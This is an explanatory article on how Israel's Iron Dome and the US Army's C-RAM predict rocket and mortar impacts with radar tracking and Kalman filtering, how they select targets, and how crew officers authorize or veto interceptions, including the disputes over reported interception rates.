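# Human Authorization in Rocket, Artillery and Mortar Defense: Iron Dome and C-RAM

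## Rocket and mortar defense and the people who run it

Rocket, artillery and mortar defense is the part of air defense that destroys short-range projectiles in flight, before they land on a town or a military base. Israel's Iron Dome protects populated areas with small guided missiles. The US Army's C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar) protects single bases with a rapid-fire gun. Soldiers and journalists also use "C-RAM" for all such defenses, including Iron Dome, but here it means only the American system. In both systems, radars and computers track each projectile, predict where it will land and propose a shot, which a crew member authorizes.

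### Unguided projectiles

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the field manual for air and missile defense, treats rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs as one class of threat. A rocket's motor burns only briefly after launch, and a shell or mortar bomb normally gets its whole push inside the barrel. After that, the projectile has no propulsion and, in the ordinary unguided types, no steering, so it follows a nearly ballistic path, an arc shaped by gravity and air resistance. Once a radar has tracked part of the arc, a computer can extrapolate the rest and estimate the predicted impact point, where the projectile will land if nothing stops it.

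Most of these weapons are small. Common rockets are 57 to 127 millimeters in diameter, and common mortar bombs are 60 to 120. Artillery shells are 122 to 155 millimeters and seldom travel more than 20 to 30 kilometers. Rockets of 200 millimeters and above fly more than 40 kilometers, and a few fly more than 300. Some now have guidance, which makes them begin to resemble ballistic missiles.

Rockets and mortar bombs can also be fired in large numbers. Vehicle-mounted launchers can fire volleys of 20 to 40 rockets, and several launchers can fire together. Irregular forces use improvised launchers and delayed firing, which limits the harm that return fire can do to them. The attacker gives up accuracy, and the projectiles scatter. *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, 2016) uses the term "statistical distribution projectiles" for rockets and mortar bombs guided only by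 the calculations of the people who launch them. In the fighting of November 2012, more than 100 projectiles fired from Gaza exploded inside Gaza, and many others fell into the sea. A defender who can tell early which projectiles will hit something does not have to intercept the rest.

This shortcut does not work for other airborne threats. A cruise missile steers itself, can fly lower than 50 meters and can take an indirect route, so its target may be hard to predict from its current course. Large ballistic missiles follow an arc, but they are guided, and the more advanced ones carry decoys or warheads that maneuver on the way down. Drones are slow and hard to pick out on radar, and their operators can redirect them. Aircraft carry people and may be friendly or civilian.

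In most air defense, the hard part is determining what an object is and who sent it. With a mortar bomb, the main problem is predicting where it will land, a physics calculation that computers do very well. Identification still matters because friendly helicopters and airplanes may be in the same airspace, but less of the problem calls for human judgment than when a crew faces an unknown aircraft.

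### The parts of a battery

A battery, the basic unit of such a defense, has a radar, a battle management computer, launchers or guns, and a cabin or shelter where the crew works at screens. The U.S. Army manual divides their work into a sequence of steps. The radar searches the sky, detects an object and tracks it. The crew and the software then identify the object by determining whether it is hostile and what type it is. Threat evaluation establishes what the object is heading for, where it is predicted to hit and when it will arrive. Weapons assignment then pairs the threat with a particular launcher or gun. The crew or the system engages only after these steps, and the battery then assesses whether the shot worked and whether there is time for another.

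Authorization comes just before the engagement. In American doctrine, a chain of commanders has the power to authorize shots, and the manual calls for delegating that power to the lowest level possible. When a projectile will land within a minute, that level is the crew in the cabin.

### Iron Dome

Iron Dome grew out of Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, the armed movement based in Lebanon. According to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page from the Washington research institute CSIS, Hezbollah launched 3,970 rockets into Israel during that war, 901 of which landed in population centers, and the attacks killed 44 Israelis. Rockets and mortar bombs from Gaza had also been hitting southern Israel for years. Development began in 2007. American defense officials doubted the project at first and pointed to a cheaper weapon of their own, the Phalanx gun. Israel deployed the first battery near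 Beersheba in March 2011, and it shot down its first rocket the following month.

A battery has one radar, a battle management and weapon control unit and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 interceptor missiles called Tamirs. The army scatters the launchers away from the crew and operates them over a wireless link, so one battery can cover up to 150 square kilometers. A Tamir is three meters long and weighs 90 kilograms. The ground radar guides it for the first part of its flight, then a small radar in the missile helps it close in, and its warhead bursts into fragments to destroy the rocket.

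Estimates of a Tamir interceptor's price have come down from $100,000 to between $40,000 and $50,000, which is still a lot to spend on stopping a rocket that would land in an open field. The battery therefore uses a map of defended areas and normally ignores anything predicted to land outside them. In the summer of 2014, armed groups in Gaza launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar bombs at Israel. According to CSIS, the defense treated around 800 of them as threats to population centers and shot down 735. It did not try to intercept the remaining 3,700 or so, more than four-fifths of the total.

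Israel developed Iron Dome in response to unguided rockets. It has since upgraded the system to counter drones and other missiles, and has kept it in use through the 2026 war with Iran.

### C-RAM

The American system is older, and the Army put it together quickly. In June 2004 the Multi-National Corps-Iraq, the US-led command there, filed an urgent request for protection against the rockets and mortar bombs landing on its bases. The Army connected equipment that it or the other services already had, rather than designing a new weapon, and bought the alarms commercially. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, an entry in its 2012 weapons handbook, lists the main pieces: radars built to locate enemy mortars and artillery, an existing air defense command program called FAAD C2, loudspeakers and lights to warn the base, and the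 land-based Phalanx gun.

The Pentagon's testing office reviewed the system in its fiscal 2006 report, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*. The warning equipment had reached Iraq in February 2005 and the gun in May. At the time of the review, seven bases had the warning equipment but only one had the gun, so for most troops C-RAM meant an alarm and a few seconds to take cover. The testers found both the warnings and the gun very effective in reducing casualties. They also found that the units' organization and tactics were ad hoc. These had been developed during demonstrations and in the field, without years of prior thought about what the console operator should do.

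The gun came from the Navy, which has carried the Phalanx on its ships since 1980 as a last defense against missiles. It is a six-barreled 20-millimeter weapon with its own radar. According to the U.S. Navy, it fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and its magazine holds 1,550, so continuous fire at full rate would empty it in about 20 seconds. The Army put the gun on a trailer with a generator and cooling water so it could be used on land. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, because falling bullets could otherwise kill people on the base or in nearby neighborhoods.

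The gun defends a single point, with an effective range of roughly two kilometers. A circle of that radius covers about 12.5 square kilometers, less than a tenth of the area one Iron Dome battery can defend. The gun can't engage a projectile until it is almost overhead.

A Phalanx gun can work without a human operator on a ship, but the Army added a human check when it adopted the gun for C-RAM. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quotes the Navy's description of a gun that performs its own search, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. That independence was a hazard at a base in Iraq, where friendly aircraft came and went, and C-RAM's stated mission included avoiding hits on them. The Army's version has a control station and an infrared camera, which the manufacturer, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* let operators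 track and identify a target by eye before they engage it.

### Authorization and veto

The degree of human control that such a check provides is usually rated on a scale. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018) set out five levels, drawing on research into how people supervise machinery. Sharkey, a roboticist, chaired a committee campaigning for robot arms control. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021) adapted the levels for a study of 28 air defense systems. It also sorted the levels using the popular image of a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting, in which a person may be in the loop, on it (watching, and stepping in when necessary) or out of it. Human Rights Watch uses the same image with different definitions, and the table applies both sets of definitions to the five levels.

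| Level | Who does what | Bode and Watts | Human Rights Watch definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack | in the loop | in the loop |
| b | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | in the loop | in the loop |
| c | A program selects the target and a person must approve before the attack | on the loop | in the loop |
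| d | A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto | on the loop | on the loop |
| e | A program selects the target and attacks with no person involved | out of the loop | out of the loop |

The columns differ at level c, where a person approves a machine's proposal. Most accounts of Iron Dome describe this level. Bode and Watts classify the person's role by who picks the target. If the program picks it, the person is only reacting and is therefore on the loop. Human Rights Watch considers the person in the loop if the weapon can't fire without a human command.

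Others use the terms differently. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg have "little doubt" that Iron Dome is autonomous, because it can identify, track and engage targets without a person. They add that the legal scholar Michael Schmitt counts it among human-supervised autonomous weapons and calls systems of this kind "human in the loop" because their supervisors can override them. Human Rights Watch uses "human *on* the loop" for systems that a supervisor can override.

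The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even when an operator can override it. The same battery therefore falls outside the definition when it cannot fire until someone approves, and inside it when switched to fire unless someone objects. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people still routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised".

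Asking what happens if the operator does nothing is simpler than using the "loop" terms. If a shot needs *authorization*, the system does not fire without the operator's approval, so a distracted crew lets the rocket through. If the operator has a *veto* instead, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so a distracted crew lets a mistaken shot go ahead. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make the same distinction in their version of the scale, between a human who must approve an attack beforehand and one who can override the program's choices and abort.

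American policy did not require a person to authorize each interception, only to be able to veto it. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, provided the weapons did not select people as targets.

Sources disagree on whether a C-RAM operator authorizes fire or can only veto it. Human Rights Watch cites an Army publication in which the operator certifies the target, which sounds like authorization. It also quotes Peter W. Singer, a writer on military robotics, who says the operator "really only exercises veto power" and has half a second to use it. Bode and Watts argue more generally that the distinction can disappear in practice, because at machine speed a required approval becomes a veto with a time limit.

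Sharkey rejects level c as well as d and e, arguing that people who approve a computer's suggestions come to trust them and stop looking for contrary evidence. This argument may need adjusting for rocket defense. Sharkey wants to protect deliberation about whether a target is legitimate and whom an attack might harm by accident. There is little doubt that a rocket heading for an apartment block is a legitimate target, and holding fire may well endanger civilians more than intercepting it. But if so little is left to deliberate about, it is harder to see what the approval is for, or whether the person who gives it decides anything.

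## How the computer predicts impact and selects targets

The Israeli military has given only an outline of how Iron Dome selects targets. Captain Eytan Buchman, one of its spokesmen, said in The Algemeiner's *Is Iron Dome a Failure?* that the system protects strategic sites as well as populated areas. The algorithms for both Iron Dome and C-RAM are secret, but the underlying engineering problem is an old one, and the open literature on it is detailed. The steps below follow that literature. A real battery must do something equivalent to each step, but its methods and numbers may differ.

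### From radar echoes to a track

A radar measures an object's distance, compass direction and angle above the horizon, each with a slight error. An angular error of a thousandth of a radian, about a seventeenth of a degree, shifts the measured position of an object 20 kilometers away by 20 meters.

A single echo could be a bird or electronic noise, so the computer starts a track only when several echoes line up along a path that a real object could fly. *Impact Point Prediction for Thrusting Projectiles in the Presence of Wind* (Bar-Shalom, Willett and colleagues, 2012), partly funded by the US Army, describes one method, which fits a straight line through the first few positions, then tries more complicated curves until the remaining errors are no bigger than the radar's known inaccuracy would produce. The computer must then match each new echo to the right track, which gets harder when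 20 rockets leave one launcher together. According to CSIS, the manufacturer of Iron Dome's radar gives the radar's capacity as up to 1,100 targets in air surveillance.

The computer also has to establish that the object is ballistic, rather than an airplane, for example, because the rest of the method depends on it. A standard technique is to run several models of motion on the same echoes and give the most weight to the one that best predicts the next echo. *Combat System Filter Engineering* (Hays and Fatemi, 2020) applies this technique to an object on a ballistic path, using three models that assume constant velocity, constant acceleration, and acceleration that changes at a constant rate.

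Ravindra, Bar-Shalom and Willett (2010), in *Projectile Identification and Impact Point Prediction*, use radar measurements from the first part of the flight to work out whether fins or spin keep the projectile stable. This helps separate mortar bombs, which usually have fins, from artillery shells, which usually spin. Misidentifying the object can matter far more than a small error in its speed. In 2018, for example, Iron Dome launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza.

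### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the usual tool for estimating an object's position and velocity from noisy position measurements. It repeats two steps. First it uses the current estimate and the laws of motion to predict where the object will be at the next radar measurement, and how far off that prediction is likely to be. Then it updates the estimate to a value between the prediction and the measurement, closer to whichever is more reliable.

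For a single quantity, such as altitude, the second step is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the measurement. If the filter predicts an altitude of 5,000 meters with a typical error of 30 meters, and a radar with a typical error of 10 meters measures 5,040, then K is 900 / (900 + 100), or 0.9, and the new estimate is 5,036 meters. Its typical error is about 9.5 meters, smaller than the error of either the prediction or the measurement.

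The filter can estimate velocity even if the radar measures only positions, because a wrong velocity makes the predictions miss in the same direction each time. *UltimateKalman* (2022), which presents software for such filters, includes a textbook exercise that shows how little data the method needs. A simulated projectile moves under gravity and drag for two minutes, and the filter receives noisy positions from only 20 seconds in the middle. The filter must then run forward to find where and when the projectile lands, and backward to find where it started, as an army does to locate an enemy mortar.

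Kalman's original filter is optimal only if the equations of motion are linear, and drag makes them nonlinear because it grows roughly with the square of speed. Hays and Fatemi describe the common workarounds. An extended Kalman filter replaces the true equations with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate, and it can become unstable if the model of the motion is poor. An unscented filter carries a small set of sample points through the full equations. A particle filter does something similar with many random samples, which can be more accurate but takes more computing.

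### The predicted impact point

Once the computer has a position and a velocity, it can extrapolate. Without air resistance, a projectile that leaves flat ground at speed v and angle θ travels a distance of

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. At 45 degrees, sin(2θ) is 1, so a rocket that reaches 20 kilometers must leave at √(20,000 × 9.81), or about 443 meters per second.

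Because the range depends on the square of the speed, one extra meter per second adds 2v/g to the range, about 90 meters. An error of one degree in the angle changes the range by only 12 meters in this example, because 45 degrees gives the longest range and the range changes little near that angle. For the same rocket at 30 degrees, a one-degree error would move the impact point by about 350 meters. A sideways error of 1 meter per second grows to 64 meters over the 64-second flight at 45 degrees.

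The region of likely impact is therefore an ellipse, longer along the line of flight than across it. If the velocity estimate has a typical error of 1 meter per second in every direction, the predicted impact point has a typical error of 90 meters along that line and 64 meters across it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues draw the ellipse large enough to contain the true impact point 99% of the time. For this rocket, it would extend about 270 meters ahead of and behind the predicted point and 190 meters to each side.

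The ellipse shrinks quickly as tracking continues, because more measurements average out the noise and a longer stretch of the path gives a better measure of speed. The table uses illustrative numbers, not Iron Dome's, and assumes a radar that measures position ten times a second with a typical error of 10 meters.

| Tracking time | Typical error in speed | Resulting error in range |
|---|---|---|
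| 1 second | 11 m/s | 1,000 m |
| 2 seconds | 3.9 m/s | 350 m |
| 4 seconds | 1.4 m/s | 120 m |
| 8 seconds | 0.5 m/s | 44 m |

Each doubling of the tracking time cuts the prediction error to about a third. The actual reduction is somewhat larger, because less flight time remains for an error in speed to grow. The prediction is most accurate just before impact, when it is too late to act on it.

This matters most at the edge of a town. Suppose the predicted impact point is in a field, 100 meters past the last houses along the line of flight. With the errors in the table, the chance that the rocket will hit the town is about 39% after two seconds of tracking. If the predicted point stays where it is, the chance falls to 21% after four seconds and about 1% after eight. The battery could wait for a more certain prediction, but that would leave less time for an interceptor to reach the rocket.

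### Drag, motors and homemade rockets

The range formula is inaccurate in air because drag shortens the arc and makes the descent steeper than the climb. In the model that Bar-Shalom and colleagues use, drag depends on the projectile's speed, how that speed compares with the speed of sound, and the density of the air, which falls with altitude. The rocket in the example leaves the ground faster than sound. Even without drag, it would slow to 313 meters per second at the top of its arc, so it passes through the speeds at which drag changes most sharply. No simple formula covers all these effects, so the computer has to calculate the forces, move the simulated projectile forward by a fraction of a second, and repeat until the projectile reaches the ground.

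Predicting the impact point is harder while the rocket's motor is burning. Thrust pushes the rocket forward while drag pulls it back along the same line, and the radar can measure only the combined effect. A strong motor with high drag therefore looks much like a weaker motor with low drag, although the two rockets will behave differently once the fuel runs out. Bar-Shalom and colleagues run four sets of filters, each with a different initial guess about drag, and keep the set that best fits the echoes. Even so, they write that a meaningful prediction isn't possible until the motor burns out, unless the burnout time is known in advance. A motor that brings a rocket to 443 meters per second in two seconds adds more than 2 meters per second every hundredth of a second. Misjudging the burnout by that long moves the predicted impact point by about 200 meters.

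If the model leaves out wind, a tailwind carries the projectile beyond the predicted impact point, and a crosswind pushes it to one side. In a journal version of the work under the same title, Yuan, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2014) found in simulations that the tracker can compensate fully if it has the wind data.

Many of the rockets from Gaza are made in small workshops, and two of the same model may differ in propellant, weight and fins. The computer therefore can't rely on a table of known drag values and burn times, and has to estimate these from each rocket's track. Being hard to aim doesn't necessarily make a rocket hard to predict, because the radar follows its actual path, not the one its crew intended. The prediction can be wrong if the rocket's behavior changes after the computer has made its estimate, for example if it loses a fin and starts to tumble.

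### The selection threshold

The computer now has an ellipse and a map of defended areas. The natural way to combine them is to calculate p, the probability that the projectile will land inside a defended area, and to engage if p is above some threshold. Israel hasn't disclosed whether Iron Dome calculates p explicitly. It could instead draw a safety margin around each town and engage any projectile predicted to land inside the margin, which would lead to similar decisions.

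Any such rule can lead to two kinds of error. If the threshold is high, some rockets that the battery ignores will hit the town, and if it is low, the battery will fire interceptors at rockets that would have landed in fields. Imagine 100 rockets, of which 15 have a 95% chance of landing in a town, 10 have a 40% chance, 15 have a 10% chance and 60 have a 1% chance. On average, about 20 would land in the town if the battery intercepted none.

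| Engage if p is above | Rockets engaged | Engaged but harmless | Ignored but land in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| 25% | 25 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 40 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 100 | 79.7 | 0 |

These figures are averages, and they count only errors in selecting targets, not interceptors that miss. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% uses ten more interceptors and keeps four more rockets out of the town. Lowering it from 25% to 5% uses another 15 and stops only one or two more rockets. Better tracking improves the overall tradeoff because it moves each rocket's estimated chance of hitting the town closer to 0% or 100%.

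Firing an interceptor is worth the money when the probability p that the rocket would hit something worth protecting is greater than C / (kL), where C is the interceptor's cost, k is its probability of success, and L is the value of the harm prevented by stopping a rocket that would have hit. If an interceptor costs $50,000, works 90% of the time and prevents $5 million in harm, the threshold is only about 1%. On price alone, the battery should fire at almost anything that might hit a town. The stronger reason to hold back is that launchers can run out, and an interceptor fired at a rocket headed for an empty field isn't available for the next one. The right threshold therefore depends on how many more rockets are coming. Radar can't measure that, so people have to judge it before the attack, when they set the system's maps and rules.

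### One base, and an alarm

C-RAM uses the same kind of prediction over a much smaller area. Many projectiles that will land well away from the base never come within range of its gun, so the computer has fewer of them to sort. Shorter flights also reduce the effect of speed errors on the predicted impact point. For a mortar bomb that travels 5 kilometers at 45 degrees, without drag, an error of 1 meter per second moves that point by 45 meters, half as much as for the 20-kilometer rocket. But the bomb is in the air for only 32 seconds, so there is less time to track it.

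The prediction also triggers the base's alarm, which doesn't need the same threshold as the gun. Unnecessary alarms send people to shelter, and too many teach people to ignore them, but a missing alarm leaves people exposed. Firing the gun puts friendly aircraft at risk. It would make sense to sound the alarm at a lower probability than is required to fire, though the Army's actual settings aren't public. Bar-Shalom and colleagues propose their 99% ellipse as a "warning zone", which would alert everyone the projectile could plausibly hit.

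More precise predictions also let Israel sound its public sirens in smaller areas. The country had 25 warning zones in 2006 and 248 in 2015, so fewer people have to run for shelter with each alert.

### How many rockets Iron Dome ignores

The clearest evidence that selection works on a large scale is the number of rockets Iron Dome does not intercept. In the fighting of November 2012, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) counted 1,506 rockets. Of these, 152 fell inside Gaza, 875 landed in open areas, 421 were shot down and 58 hit urban areas. So about 65% of the rockets that reached Israel landed in open areas without being intercepted. Michael Armstrong, who studies missile combat at Brock University, gives comparable figures for later conflicts in *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*, written for The National Interest after the fighting of August 2022.

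| Conflict | Rockets reaching Israel that threatened populated areas | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 35% | 65% |
| Summer 2014 | 24% | 76% |
| May 2021 | 36% | 64% |
| August 2022 | 40% | 60% |

The figure for 2014 is lower than the "more than four-fifths" derived from CSIS's numbers because CSIS counts everything the armed groups launched, including mortar bombs. Rockets that fall inside Gaza need no decision from the battery, so a share based only on rockets that reached Israel is the fairer measure. It is still an indirect measure of selection, because analysts count a rocket as a threat if it hit a populated area or if Iron Dome shot it down, and nobody can check where a destroyed rocket would have landed.

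There is no reliable figure for the period since October 2023. The IDF's *Largest Deployment of Aerial Defense Batteries Ever* (2023) reports about 9,500 rocket launches in the first month of the war. About 12% of them fell in Gaza, and soldiers intercepted "thousands" in the defended areas. FDD's Long War Journal's *Israel has intercepted 9,500 rockets fired thanks to its multi-layered air defense* (2023) presents the launches as interceptions in its headline, but its text gives 2,000 interceptions of rockets from Gaza. The Jerusalem Post also gives 2,000, but only for "more complex" rockets. If 2,000 were the total, Iron Dome would have left about three-quarters of the arriving rockets alone, as in 2014, but the sources are too inconsistent to establish that. An IDF spokesman told reporters that October, "I'm not going to tell the enemy the number of our intercepts," according to All Israel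 News.

### What the 90% rate counts

Iron Dome's best-known statistic is its interception rate of about 90%, a figure the IDF gave again for May 2021 (Lappin, *Iron Dome sustains interception rate*). It is a percentage of the rockets the system selected for interception, not of all rockets launched. News reports often omit this distinction. During the fighting of May 2023, Israel National News wrote that militants had fired 880 rockets, that Iron Dome had intercepted 91% of them and that a fifth had fallen inside Gaza, shares that add up to 111%.

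Even with the right denominator, the rate measures how well the interceptors perform and provides little information about how well the system selects targets. A rate based only on engagements leaves out a rocket that the battery wrongly ignores and that hits a house, and it counts shooting down a rocket headed for a field as a success. An overly cautious threshold could therefore waste a third of the interceptors without lowering the rate.

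Since 2012, critics have disputed the claim that the interceptors destroy nine out of ten targets. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longtime critic of missile defense claims, studied photographs and videos of interception attempts and estimated that the rate was below 5%. Richard Lloyd, a warhead specialist, used similar evidence and estimated 30 to 40%. Both argued that most of the interceptors approached at angles from which they were unlikely to detonate or break up the rocket's warhead. If only the casing is damaged, the rocket still falls and explodes, perhaps on the same town. The critics also pointed out that Israeli police recorded 109 hits on urban areas in November 2012, while the IDF reported 58. Using the police figure lowers the interception rate for that conflict from 88% to 79%, even if every claimed interception was real.

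Defenders of the system replied that the military has much better recordings than the amateur videos the critics relied on, and that deaths and damage per rocket had fallen since Iron Dome arrived. The decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because Israel was also building shelters and improving its sirens. Armstrong tried to separate the effect of interceptions from the effect of these measures by looking at insurance claims for property damage, which shelters don't prevent. Adjusted for warhead size, claims per rocket in 2012 were 32% lower than in the 2006 Lebanon war but 10% higher than in the Gaza fighting of 2008–2009, before Iron Dome existed. That suggests interceptors stopped at most a third of the dangerous rockets in 2012, and possibly far fewer. In 2014, claims per rocket were 59 to 75% lower than in the two conflicts before Iron Dome. These estimates include dangerous rockets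 aimed at places with no battery nearby, so they should be lower than the interception rate for rockets the system engaged. They are consistent with a system that performed worse than publicized in 2012 and worked well by 2014, and they are hard to reconcile with Postol's figure of 5%.

The IDF has also given inconsistent figures. In August 2022 it claimed a 97% interception rate for that month's fighting, and Armstrong noticed that of two IDF briefings held two days apart, one put the rates for 2012 and 2014 at 75% and 80%, and the other at 86% and 89%. Outsiders can't verify any of these figures, and Israel has a reason to exaggerate, since it wants its enemies to think rockets are useless. Still, The National Interest reports one Israeli injury for every 294 rockets in 2022, compared with one for every 40 in 2014, as well as successful trials by the US Army and Marine Corps, so a rate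 of around 90% in recent years is believable.

*Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says* (Scheer, 2026) reports the newest and highest claim, made in a May 2026 speech by Yuval Steinitz, chairman of the state-owned company that makes the system. Steinitz said that Hamas and Hezbollah had fired some 40,000 rockets since October 2023, and that Iron Dome had intercepted "most of them" with a success rate of around 98 or even 99%. Taken literally, that would mean that Iron Dome had made more than 20,000 interceptions and no longer let most of the rockets it detected pass. More likely, the percentage again refers to the rockets selected for interception. *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2026), published seven weeks later, gives no success rate and says only that the system made "thousands" of interceptions during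 the war.

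## What an Iron Dome crew authorizes

Once the battle management computer has selected a rocket, someone in the battery's control cabin decides whether to launch an interceptor at it. Israel doesn't publish the firing procedure, but crew members and the official who runs the country's missile defense programs have described parts of it in interviews, and they all say a person makes the decision to fire. Researchers disagree about whether a battery can also fire without human approval.

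### The people in the cabin

The Israeli company mPrest supplies the battle management software. According to mPrest's *UK's Air Defence in Falklands Embodies IRON DOME Technology*, the software builds the air picture, classifies targets, calculates interceptions and controls launches. Block (2017), in *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, cites a company brochure that shows five positions in the control center: a commander, two interception officers, an officer responsible for the picture of the battle, and a system officer.

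The crew can be smaller on a quiet shift. Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers* profiles Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, who was in charge of an Iron Dome crew at Eilat one night in February 2017. He had one other soldier and a technician with him, plus two newcomers who were there to learn.

Kisilov was 23, which is not unusual. Moshe Patel, head of the Defense Ministry's Israel Missile Defense Organization, which develops these systems, said in CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023) that most of the officers aren't engineers and have only recently finished high school. They train on simulations built into the equipment they will use in combat.

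The person who decides to fire may not be the one who presses the switch. Lieutenant O, whose full name the army withholds, ran Iron Dome shifts in the Haifa region. In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, he explains that the officer in charge of the shift decides and then gives the others approval to fire. Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome*, whose main source is an operator named Elisha, describes a soldier pushing the firing switch. Together, the accounts suggest that the officer gives a spoken order and a soldier then presses the switch, though on a small crew the same person could do both.

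### From a red mark to a launch

Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, which seems to date from when the system was still in testing, gives the most detailed description of the screen. The crew works from a digital map that shows each rocket's launch point, current position, predicted impact point and recommended interception. The map also shows the battery's launchers, the defended areas, the areas where a rocket can land without doing harm, and the airspace where the crew must take extra care because of friendly aircraft. A separate chart ranks the targets the battery is engaging.

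When a rocket threatens a defended area, the software marks it in red and, within a few seconds, evaluates more than 800 ways to intercept it, each a different match of rocket, interceptor and launcher. Defense Update doesn't break the number down, but four launchers and a possible meeting point every tenth of a second along 20 seconds of the rocket's path would give 4 × 200 = 800 combinations. Each would have its own latest launch time, because the interceptor needs time to reach the meeting point, so fewer plans remain available as the officer looks at the screen.

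The software looks for a plan that destroys the rocket outside the defended area. The plan also has to respect no-fire zones, limit damage on the ground and keep the interceptor away from friendly aircraft. The computer then proposes the plan it ranks highest and asks for permission to launch. The operator has three ways to fire:

- approve the proposal, in which case the launch follows immediately
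- pick another plan from the list
- override the list and name a particular asset to use, such as one launcher

The operator can also refuse. For example, an officer might choose a different launcher because the proposed one is nearly empty or its crew is outside reloading it.

With a single press, the officer agrees that the object is a rocket, that it is heading for something worth protecting and that this launcher should deal with it. The officer also accepts where the debris will fall. Block points out that debris from an interception can kill people below, and reports the manufacturers' claim that the warhead bursts over a neutral area to reduce that risk. Nobody in the cabin could redo the calculations behind these judgments in the few seconds available, but the officer can check whether the result makes sense on the map.

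In Patel's account, the operator does more than approve launches. The computer recommends shooting or not shooting, and the operator can overrule either recommendation. The operator can launch when the computer gives an interception only a 50% chance of working, or hold fire even when the computer calculates that an interception is certain to destroy the target. Patel also said that computers divide targets among Israel's defense systems automatically, but an operator who doubts that Iron Dome will be enough can add a shot from David's Sling, a longer-range system.

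Because the officer can overrule the computer, the officer's role falls somewhere between level b on Sharkey's scale, choosing from a program's list, and level c, approving the program's choice. Patel gave no figures on how often officers overrule the computer.

### What the officers say they decide

The fullest account of a single decision describes Kisilov's interception. It was close to 11 at night, and he had no intelligence warning of an attack when four targets appeared on the screen, coming from Egypt's Sinai Peninsula. He had to make sure they were rockets, because the radar also picks up birds and clouds. He also had to judge whether they threatened Israelis or were part of the fighting between Egypt's army and local militants in Sinai. He asked the technician, whose display showed slightly different data, what he was seeing. When the technician agreed that Eilat was in danger, Kisilov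 decided to intercept, 14 seconds after the targets appeared.

Some of that work repeated what the software had already done. The computer classifies objects by how they move, and Kisilov, looking at data from the same radar, concluded that this one moved like a rocket. A second look at the same data will catch some mistakes but won't catch an error in the radar's measurements. The conversation with the technician was a better check because he had partly different information.

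Lieutenant O spoke more generally about his decisions, telling The Jerusalem Post that each incident is different and that the officer shoots down some threats and lets others go. In some cases he had only three to five seconds. He called the task "very defined" but also said it takes creativity. These remarks are easier to reconcile if orders settle most cases in advance and leave the unusual ones to the officer. Kisilov, too, said he acted on existing orders and his training.

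Letting a rocket fall can also count as a decision. Captain Dvir, a battery commander on his first day in the job, told Israel National News about a Friday night when dozens of rockets came from Gaza. He said his soldiers intercepted more than 15, and the rest fell in open areas at the discretion of the interception center's commanders. His account may overstate how much thought the commanders gave each rocket. If the computer recommends holding fire and the officer does nothing, the rocket falls on open ground whether or not anyone considered it.

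When there is more time, the decision moves up the chain of command. O recalled getting permission from a more senior official before shooting down an enemy drone on an intelligence mission. Israel's other air defenses show the same pattern. In July 2014 Lieutenant Ron Shavit, then a new officer with a Patriot battery, spotted a drone coming out of Gaza and radioed the commander of the air force for permission before firing. In March 2017 Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked, barely 20, launched a much rarer and more expensive Arrow interceptor at a missile from Syria without consulting anyone, because the missile could have landed while he was asking. The time available seems to affect who authorizes a shot more than the price of the interceptor does.

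Iron Dome officers learn early that they will usually be on their own. During training, Kisilov kept asking his instructors whether he was doing well, but they never answered, to teach him that he would have nobody to ask in a real attack.

### What a person may know that the computer doesn't

An officer who sees only what the computer has processed has little reason to overrule it. The case for human approval is stronger when the crew also has information from other sources. The table lists the most likely kinds of such information and whether the Iron Dome soldiers mention them.

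| Information | What the computer probably has | What the soldiers say |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | Protected airspace, and any flights it has received data on | None of them mentions it |
| Intelligence warnings | No account describes a link | Kisilov had none that night |
| Who is fighting whom | Only the rocket's path | Kisilov considered the fighting in Sinai |
| Interceptor supplies | Interceptors on the launchers, but perhaps not when more will arrive | Elisha worries about wasting them |
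| People in open areas | Only the defended areas on its map | Elisha gives the example of a child |

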